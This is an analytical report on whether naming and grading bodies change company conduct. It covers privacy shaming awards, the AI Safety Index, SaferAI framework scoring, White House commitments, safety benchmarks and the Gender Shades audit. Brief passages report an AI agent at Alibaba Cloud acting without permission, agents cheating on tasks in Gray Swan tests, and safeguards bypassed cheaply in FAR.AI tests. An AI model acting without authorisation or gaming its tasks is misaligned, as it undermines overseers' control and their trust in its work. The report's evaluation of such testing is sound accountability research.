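H&M was fined €35.3 million two weeks after its 2020 award, as the organisers point out. The case was already nearly a year old by then, and the Hamburg data protection commissioner's statement doesn't mention the award. Managers at an H&M service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs since at least 2014. In October 2019 a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for several hours, and the newspapers found out. The commissioner read the press reports, ordered H&M to freeze the files, obtained about 60 gigabytes of data and questioned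 numerous witnesses, according to EDPB's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020).

Other reports confirm that the investigation preceded the award. It was public by January 2020, eight months before the award, when Reuters' *Fashion retailer H&M says data protection breaches unacceptable* (2020) quoted H&M as saying it was cooperating. Bloomberg Law's *H&M German Unit Fined $41.4 Million for Snooping on Staff* (2020) reports that H&M's chief executive said after the fine that the incident had gone to the authority at the end of 2019. Even the award speech, BigBrotherAwards' *Hennes & Mauritz (H&M)* (2020), says that the regulator had been dealing with the case since the first press reports.

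The award might have affected the size of the fine or when it was announced, but there's no sign that it did. H&M also apologised to its staff and paid them compensation, but the award can't have prompted either, because the speech already discusses the apology and the planned payments. The speech also included original reporting. Several employees had shown the speaker the notes kept on them, and staff were angry that the team leaders who had spied on them would also get the €2,500 payment.

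**Microsoft 365 in schools.** Eisenmann's plan was stopped. The organisers say they "unleashed broad resistance" to it, but the state's data protection commissioner, Stefan Brink, had been working on it for more than two years before the award. His office's timeline, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Zeitlicher Ablauf der Begleitung zum Projekt MS 365 im Rahmen der Bildungsplattform* (2021), begins with a meeting in June 2018. By December 2019 his office was warning the ministry about data flowing to Microsoft, and in July 2020 it delivered a critical opinion. The award speech quotes his doubts at length, so at this stage the regulator was influencing the jury rather than the reverse.

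The ministry didn't back down after the award either. It revised its risk assessment in October 2020 and launched a pilot with schools at the end of November. Brink's office advised on the pilot and measured what data the software actually sent. In May 2021 Brink called the risks unacceptably high and advised against using the software in schools (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *Bildungsplattform BW*, 2021). Schools couldn't fully trace what data Microsoft processed or why, and some transfers had no apparent legal basis. His advice applied to the version he had tested, and he didn't entirely rule out a lawful one. Kultusministerium Baden-Württemberg (2022) says the ministry accepted his recommendation and began looking at alternatives. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2022) likewise attributes the outcome to the pilot.

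The award may still have helped. Brink had only an advisory role in this project, so the ministry could choose whether to listen to him, and listening was probably easier once many people disliked the plan. But the award was one of several objections. Another was Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zur Verwendung von Cloud-Software in Schulen*, a joint appeal by a group of organisations. The technical findings seem to have mattered much more than any of these objections.

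**Metro** is the organisers' best case, because no regulator was already forcing the change. They say they uncovered the RFID chips that Metro was hiding in customer cards. They did help to uncover them, but not through the award. The 2003 award speech said that loyalty cards could carry such chips, but not that Metro's already did.

The chips were discovered more than three months later, when FoeBuD used an RFID reader to test some of the cards that Katherine Albrecht, an American privacy campaigner, had taken from the store during a visit it sponsored. Albrecht (2004) announced the discovery in *German RFID Scandal* on 5 February 2004 and said that neither the application form nor the signs in the store had mentioned a chip. According to Supermarket News, Metro's spokesman said that signs in the DVD section did explain the chip, which let customers aged 16 or over watch film trailers. BigBrotherAwards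 (2003) now says the award was for trying to smuggle chips into customer cards, but the jury did not give that reason at the time.

The campaigners called a protest outside the store for 28 February. Two days before the protest, Metro announced that it would switch to cards with bar codes. Its spokesman told Blau that the reason was "protests by some groups" (*Metro Store bows to pressure from anti-RFID activists*, 2004). He said elsewhere that the chips were "just not worth it" given such an emotional debate (Anderson, *Metro Nixes RFID Chip in Loyalty Card*).

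At least one academic paper, *Assessing the Impact of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for RFID in the Retail Industry* (Thiesse, Floerkemeier and colleagues, 2007), attributes Metro's withdrawal of the cards to the award and the demonstration together. But its source is a book that Albrecht co-wrote, so this is not really independent confirmation. The hidden chip and the threat of a protest seem more likely to have been the main reasons. The award may have helped by making FoeBuD better known and journalists more interested, though it's hard to say how much.

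Metro also made only a small concession on the cards and kept the rest of its RFID programme. It had issued only about 10,000 of the cards, and a bar code could do the same job. It went on testing tags on razor blades, cream cheese and shampoo. By November 2004 it was using RFID commercially in its supply chain, according to eWeek's *Metro Group Beats Wal-Mart to RFID Punch* (2004). The jury had accepted that RFID was useful in warehouses, but it had wanted stores to destroy the tags on goods at the point of sale, and it had wanted new laws on disclosure.

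The organisers also say that Lidl, Deutsche Telekom and Deutsche Bahn won awards long before their big privacy scandals. If so, the jury was good at spotting offenders, but the awards didn't prevent the scandals. Microsoft won in 2002 and 2018, and other bodies won in 2020 and 2026 because of its services. According to DW's *Big Brother Awards* (2012), a juror said that Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom had both accepted awards. Both have attracted the jury's attention again since, so accepting an award doesn't seem to be a sign of lasting change.

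The awards may influence public debate more than any one company. In BigBrotherAwards' *Opening Adress (2020)* (2020), the former interior minister Gerhart Baum credited them with first drawing public attention to issues such as loyalty cards. The claim is plausible but nearly impossible to test, and Baum isn't impartial, since he was a guest of the organisers and had supported them since 1987.

### What does a joke gain and lose?

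The AI Darwin Awards, launched in 2025, apply the same idea to AI with much less work. They mock companies and people who showed "spectacular misjudgement" with AI and ignored obvious warnings, according to Desmarais's *AI Darwin Awards to mock the year's biggest failures in artificial intelligence*. The anonymous organisers take stories from the public, and they planned to let the public choose the winners in an online vote in January 2026.

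Before the vote, several AI models rate each story's truthfulness out of ten, and the story counts as verified if the average is above five. This is a weak test. A story that three models scored 8, 7 and 1 would pass with an average of 5.3, even though one model rated it almost certainly false. The models may also be repeating the same news reports, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. And the organisers named ChatGPT as one of the fact-checkers, although its maker, OpenAI, was an early nominee for the launch of GPT-5.

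The joke behind the AI Darwin Awards attracted attention, and an international broadcaster covered them before they had a winner, which few new campaign groups could expect. But nominees earn bonus points if their mistake has already made headlines, so well-known stories have an advantage. The German jurors are partisan, but they sign their names and look for new evidence, whereas an AI developer could dismiss an AI Darwin Award by asking who had judged it.

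The awards also mix very different kinds of failure. McDonald's was an early nominee because its recruitment chatbot, protected by the password "123456", reportedly exposed the data of 64 million people. That was a serious but ordinary security mistake, which McDonald's could fix by changing the password. GPT-5 drew a complaint because a data scientist said he had got it to carry out harmful requests without stating them directly. That problem is much harder to fix and far more relevant to whether a developer releases its models responsibly. Because the password is funnier, there is no reason to expect a public vote to rank the GPT-5 failure above it.

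### Have recognition prizes done any better?

Metro's experimental supermarket won both a shaming award and a recognition prize. Within about a year of the Big Brother Award, the trade magazine Supermarket News gave Metro its 2004 Technology Excellence Award for the same store. A company in that position can advertise the recognition prize without mentioning the shaming award.

The Big Brother Awards have sometimes included a positive prize. In 2003 the Swiss organisers honoured a customer who had revealed an insurance company's secret customer database, and an activist who had published the intrusive questions that the defence ministry asked recruits. Spain's prize went to a group opposing an EU patent directive. These prizes may encourage other people to expose or resist misconduct, but they don't give companies an award to compete for.

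The EFF Awards, given by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, are similar in practice. Private companies are eligible and self-nominations are allowed, but current staff and operating board members can't win, according to EFF. The past winners that EFF (2026) highlights include the whistleblower Chelsea Manning and the security researchers at Citizen Lab, but no large technology companies.

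The Boston Global Forum and its partner, the Michael Dukakis Institute, give the World Leader in AIWS Award, named after the institute's AI World Society project. According to Boston Global Forum's *World Leader in AIWS Award 2021* (2021), the first four winners were the head of the OECD, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the EU's ambassador to Washington. Cerf worked for Google, but the prize went to him, not the company. The 2021 ceremony led straight into a discussion of the organisers' own proposal for an international AI accord, and the ambassador praised their "Social Contract for the AI Age" in his speech. The prize therefore helps promote its organisers' ideas, which is reasonable.

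Companies can pay to enter themselves for the commercial prizes. The Cloud Awards says its *Best Consideration of Ethics and Governance in AI* prize recognises an "exemplary commitment to ethical principles". The judges score entries on innovation, impact, scalability, user experience and relevance. Privacy, governance and adherence to ethical principles can help an entry stand out but are "not formally scored". A company could therefore do well in an ethics category mainly because its product is inventive and easy to use.

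The judges work from a form and any other material the company chooses to send, so a company can leave out anything damaging or not enter at all. The organiser earns money from entrants, so it has little reason to deter them with awkward questions. The entry page mentions no way to withdraw a prize if the winner later behaves badly.

There seems to be no evidence that any of these prizes changed how an AI developer builds or releases its models. Most of the prizes reward something the winner has already done. A prize would be more likely to change a company's conduct if the company had to meet a published standard to win it and would publicly lose it for falling below that standard.

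## How do expert panels grade AI developers?

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 shows in unusual detail how a panel reaches its verdicts, because the Future of Life Institute publishes both the grades and the evidence it gave its reviewers. Judgement calls at each step, from choosing the companies to averaging the grades, could move a company up or down.

### Choosing the companies and the indicators

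To choose which companies to grade, the institute started from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website that compares AI models. It also looked at which companies were still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced research. The regional rule probably helped bring in Mistral, the only European company, which came last in the grading.

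The 37 indicators fall into six domains. The institute carried over 35 of them from the previous edition so that readers could follow each company over time. The two new ones cover how a company responds to serious safety incidents and how it governs military use of its models.

Some of the indicators are fairly neutral, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety faults in its models. Others reflect a particular view of responsible development. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company that takes the risks seriously but thinks a ban is bad policy gets no credit on that indicator. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

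The existential safety domain measures how well a company has prepared for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this, but it included the domain because many prominent researchers consider the problem urgent. Including it lowered the grades considerably, as the arithmetic below shows.

### What did the reviewers see?

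Staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies' own policies, research papers and system cards (documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks). Staff also used news reports, results from benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run on several models) and evidence from other groups. For example, the nonprofit SaferAI supplied its evidence on safety frameworks.

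On 20 April the institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. The institute also asked whether each company's outside testers had financial or other ties to the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI didn't, for the first time since the index began.

Staff then arranged everything in grading sheets, with a column for each company. In the sheet on tests for biological and chemical risks, Anthropic's column describes who did the testing, which versions of the model they tested, what the tests covered and why the company decided that the model stayed below its higher danger threshold. The columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral say only "Not Mentioned", which leaves reviewers little choice but to fail those companies or guess. When a company did describe its tests, reviewers could criticise them, and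 they did. One complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities".

The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, since a Chinese company may follow binding rules or official standards instead of publishing voluntary promises. Other notes cover the EU's code of practice and new laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute provided all this as background and let the reviewers decide how much it mattered.

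Some of the evidence was out of date by the time the index appeared. The reviewers assessed Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7, but the company had released Fable 5 to the public in June. This matters most for the risk assessment domain, which is supposed to cover each company's current flagship model. It matters less for governance, which usually changes more slowly than models do.

### From seven opinions to one letter

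The reviewers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They used the American scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0 and an F 0. The institute asked them to apply absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another.

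The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. A reviewer who thought that whistleblower protection mattered more than a company's legal structure could grade accordingly. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains equally to get the overall score:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
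|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
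| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The domains count equally, so an indicator counts for less if its domain has many indicators. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each information sharing indicator would make up about 1.7% of the overall grade, and each existential safety indicator about 4.2%. Counting the domains equally limits how far a company can raise its grade just by publishing more, although disclosure also provides the evidence for the other five domains.

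The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. That may help reviewers speak freely about companies that could fund or employ them, but it hides how much the reviewers disagreed. A C for Google DeepMind could mean that every reviewer gave it a C, or that half gave it an A and half an F.

### What did the panel object to?

The panel's comments are often more useful than the letter grades. On risk assessment, the reviewers noted that no company had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people do something harmful. Google DeepMind's grading sheet does list preliminary results from one, so the finding may depend on which version of the model the trial used. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some paid their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders tested its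 model only after a period of broad use inside the company.

In governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta shared details of its policy. The reviewers thought the policy reasonable as written, but they marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising the company. Here the panel could compare a company's stated policy with its behaviour, which is difficult in most of the other domains.

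xAI failed on current harms largely because of Grok's sexualised images. Alibaba Cloud had an incident too, in which an AI agent acted without permission, but the reviewers gave the company credit for having "properly addressed it". A naming body that rewards a good response gives companies a reason to deal with incidents openly.

The panel was less consistent about military work. In their comments, the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, whose engagements they called "questionable". Yet the institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use, and that xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. Anthropic still received the highest grade in the domain, so the criticism can't have lowered its grade much.

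The reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. All three received an F for governance.

### How precise are the grades?

Anyone who tries to reproduce Anthropic's overall score from its six letters will get the wrong answer:

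(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores, not the letter grades. The letters also seem to be rounded down. Anthropic received a C+ (2.3), although its 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7). All nine published scores are higher than the average of the company's letters, which is what rounding down would produce.

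Rounding also affects the ranking. Averaging the letter grades gives Alibaba Cloud 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57, but Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 in the published scores.

OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's table therefore lists the company's grade as a C and marks it as a drop from the previous edition, but the accompanying text lists it as a C+. The C is consistent with how the other scores were converted to grades. But the drop depends on 0.02 of a point, so it doesn't mean much.

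One reviewer's grade can move a company's overall score by more than these gaps. If one of seven reviewers lowered a company's grade in one domain from a C to an F, the domain average would fall by 2/7, or about 0.29, and the overall score would fall by a sixth of that, or about 0.05. That is roughly five times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and about as much as xAI needed to avoid failing. The effect could be larger because not every reviewer graded every domain. With four reviewers in the domain, the overall score would fall by about 0.08.

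The larger gaps are more robust. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, which would take about eight such changes to close, and Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69. The index is therefore fairly good evidence that the panel thinks better of the top three companies than of the rest, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Z.ai is safer than Alibaba Cloud.

The choice of domains can move a company by a whole grade. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, so its unrounded score there was probably between 1.3 and 1.7. Without that domain, its overall score would rise to between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-. People who think existential risk is the main reason to grade these companies will want the domain to count for more than a sixth of the overall score, while those who think it is speculative will want to drop it.

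The institute's text is also a little careless about this domain. It says that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but implies that at least one company got a C-, when the best grade in the table is a D+. According to the reviewers, even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and did better than the others mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

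The institute acknowledges several limits in its grading. It can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important practices, such as spending on preventing model theft, because companies rarely disclose them. It may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. Its measure of current harms relies heavily on benchmarks, which miss problems such as the concentration of power and damage to people's ability to think for themselves. It also accepts that letting experts weigh the evidence as they see fit makes their grades less consistent.

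### Scoring what companies promise on paper

SaferAI gives its scorers much less freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scorers ignored the companies' other publications, partly because large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage.

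For each criterion, a framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps gets 50%, and only an exemplary one gets 100%. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". The criteria belong to four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% respectively, an average of 34%.

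That was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, followed by G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon both got 18%, which was the median, and xAI and NVIDIA got 16%. Magic got 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as disclosed in the paper, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place.

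These very low scores are measured against a deliberately demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational because aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. This seems a more useful target for a naming body, because a company can't easily dismiss a practice as impossible if a competitor has already committed to it.

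Stelling and colleagues published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. If Meta thinks a mark is unfair, it can point to the sentence it thinks the scorers misread, which it couldn't do with an average of confidential grades. Reasonable people can still disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, but outsiders can check how the scorers decided.

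The method's main weakness is that it grades what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also mostly reward having a process rather than having a good one, so a company could score well by setting a clear danger threshold that is far too high. A company with careful practices but a short framework would score badly.

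Companies that hadn't published a framework received no score. Six of them, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised to publish one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The AI Safety Index panel, by contrast, gave Mistral an F. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with the version that weakened its pledge to pause.

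The two methods can give different results on the same subject. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments to modelling risks and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind often used phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The panel used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but it gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. Companies had updated their frameworks in between, which may explain the change in order, but a difference this small could also easily come from the method.

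### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Graders can also use companies' own promises as the standard. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it had kept its promise.

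OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, just ahead of Anthropic with 80%. Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average across all sixteen companies was about 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. These scores are much higher than SaferAI's because the test is easier. Companies had agreed to the standards in advance and needed only to meet a minimum.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator before comparing notes. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so this agreement is weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which makes it hard to say, for example, what a company must do to fulfil a promise to "protect children". The whole group discussed each disputed case and settled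 on a final score. Unlike the AI Safety Index, they published their rate of disagreement, which helps readers judge how much to trust a one-point gap like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies did worst at showing how they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. If the paper's other numbers are right, 17% is correct. There are three indicators, so the sixteen companies could have earned 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points each, and Amazon and Google, the only others to score, got at most one each. The total is therefore at most eight points, or 16.7%.

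Low scores are also hardest to interpret in security, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

Some high scores are just as misleading. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies got a full score because they didn't make models that produce either. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. Companies could also keep a point despite doing things that worked against its purpose. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

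The study used only what companies had chosen to publish, not journalism or leaks. This is fair in that each company controls its own score, but it also means a scandal can't lower that score. The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, since a company might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify exactly what counts as fulfilling them and require companies to publish evidence.

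### Testing the models instead

A naming body can test companies' models directly instead of relying on what the companies write. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines five tests and covers 56 models. The index measures the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses. It also measures the percentage of harmless requests on similar subjects that the model answers, without which a model that refused everything would come first. The overall score combines the two percentages and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

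One of the five tests builds on *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark whose public version pairs 500 harmful requests with 500 harmless ones. Experts wrote four to seven questions for each harmful request so that a computer can use them, rather than an overall impression, to judge how dangerous a model's answer is.

Artificial Analysis deliberately began with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on context or opinion. This makes the results harder to dispute, but a model that flatters or misleads its users can still score highly. It developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make models themselves, and other industry partners helped identify the harms of most concern.

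Testing conditions also matter. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters. This is reasonable because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but a business that runs the same model with good filters may get safer results than those in the index. This difference in testing could explain part of the gap when open-weight models do worst, as they did on the tracker Whitehead described.

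Other tests report results in units that are easier to picture, such as dollars. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to reliably get past a model's safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, similar to SaferAI's calculation of what a company could score by copying its rivals.

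Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often safeguards fail on a single attempt. For chemical misuse, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once at the 1.4% rate, and about a 69% chance at the 5.7% rate. In practice attempts aren't independent, and a company might notice and block the user.

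Gray Swan also tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which Gemini 4 Neon did in 8% of runs. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

Tests like these can assess a new model much sooner than a panel that meets twice a year. But they measure a finished product under particular conditions, so they can't show whether the company protects whistleblowers, whether anyone can stop a dangerous release, or what its staff are doing with a stronger, unreleased model.

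### Do the rankings agree?

The same company can look excellent or dreadful depending on who is grading it:

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | FAR.AI's safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | 80% | Held |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | 83% | Held |
| Google or Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 77% | Failed for under $300 |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | 67% | Not tested |
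| xAI | F | 16% | Made no commitments | Failed for under $300 |

Anthropic kept 80% of its promises to the White House, but its safety framework scored 34%, so the company and a critic could truthfully cite very different marks. The order of the companies is more stable than the marks, since Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places every time. However, the scores in the first three columns rely heavily on documents that the companies published, and a company can score higher in all three by publishing more. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be.

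FAR.AI's test depends much less on those documents, and it separates Google from the other two leaders. After reviewing evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, the panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same letter as Anthropic and OpenAI. The model failed FAR.AI's test less than a month after the grades came out. Both judgements could be right, because a company can look carefully for dangerous abilities in its model and still do a poor job of stopping people from using them.

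## Did AI developers change after being named?

Johnson's best evidence was that employers near the one OSHA had named improved. In AI, the best evidence is that the named companies fixed the fault, while rivals that were not included in the first test still had it.

### Gender Shades

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, in a project called Gender Shades. The systems were from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was Face++. The researchers used 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries to compare error rates by gender and skin tone.

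The researchers published the results in February 2018 and named all three companies. Every system did worst on darker-skinned women. According to Quartz, IBM had the widest gap, with accuracy 34.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The researchers had sent the results to the companies beforehand, which gave the companies some time to prepare a response or start on a fix.

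*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
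| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

Two companies that were not named, Amazon and Kairos, make this more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone. In August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women were about the same as the named companies' rates had been before the audit. If the whole industry had been getting better at the time, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too.

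This still isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody ran this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could have been improving from an even worse starting point. They are also the only two companies in the comparison group, and the named companies weren't chosen at random. IBM and Microsoft have large research departments that might already have been working on the problem. The advance notice also makes it hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of a private email about a serious bug.

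The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its system to do well on clear portraits of politicians. The improvement might be smaller on blurry security camera pictures.

Even so, the audit seems much more likely to have had some effect than none. Conditions were close to ideal for public naming because the fault was quantified, outsiders could repeat the measurement, and the companies could reduce the fault without giving up the product.

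The audit apparently had little effect on the companies it left out. Amazon and Kairos sold the same kind of software and could have read the news coverage, yet both still had large errors six months later. This is quite different from Johnson's result. One possible reason is that an employer who reads about a neighbour's missing guardrail can check his own machines, whereas a software company might not know how it would score until it runs a similar test.

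Gender Shades is also famous partly because it worked. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms and others. It concluded that only a subset of audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that effects such as product changes or new company policies were fairly uncommon. Raji co-wrote it, so the conclusion doesn't come from opponents of auditing.

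### Did the audit drive companies out of facial recognition?

In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition business altogether, Amazon paused police use of its technology for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police without a federal law. The audit may have contributed, but it was more than two years old, and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd were a much more obvious trigger. Fortune (2020) described police use of facial recognition as a particularly live issue because it was being used at protests.

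Staff were also pressing for change. VentureBeat reported that more than 250 Microsoft employees had urged their chief executive to end contracts with police, and Amazon announced its pause within hours of that article.

Quartz traces IBM's decision partly to Gender Shades, and quotes an AI ethics researcher who credits Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji with starting the conversation. In Built In's *IBM, Amazon’s Facial Recognition Action Draws Praise, Skepticism*, a privacy entrepreneur argues instead that IBM was a small player in the market and acted to protect its profit margins. Both explanations could be true, since giving up a weak product costs a company little and an ethical reason makes the announcement sound better.

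The objection had also changed since 2018. By 2020 Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, was warning about surveillance of Black people as well as misidentification. Making a system more accurate does not reduce surveillance and may make it worse. So the withdrawal was a response to a broader campaign about policing, in which the audit was one piece of evidence.

Amazon said it hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to pass suitable rules, and Microsoft's president also called for regulation, according to Consumer Reports. Buolamwini told the magazine that society could not rely on self-regulation and asked for a federal moratorium on government use. In 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice.

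### Are developers more transparent than they were in 2023?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Much of both the rise and the fall comes from how the researchers did the scoring.

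Companies' average transparency score rose after 2023, when the researchers had searched for public information themselves. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding a point, but asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen of 19 agreed. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44, and some of the remaining gain probably came from companies pointing to documents that the researchers had missed in 2023.

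Developers did disclose new information. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, which the public probably would not have learned if nobody had asked.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose 50 points in this round, from 25 to 75, while OpenAI rose from 48 to 49. Each company was scored on the same model as before, so a new product can't explain the difference. AI21 Labs published its first model card for that model during the process, along with figures such as its carbon emissions, and newly disclosed information accounted for roughly half of the company's points. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it wasn't accurate enough.

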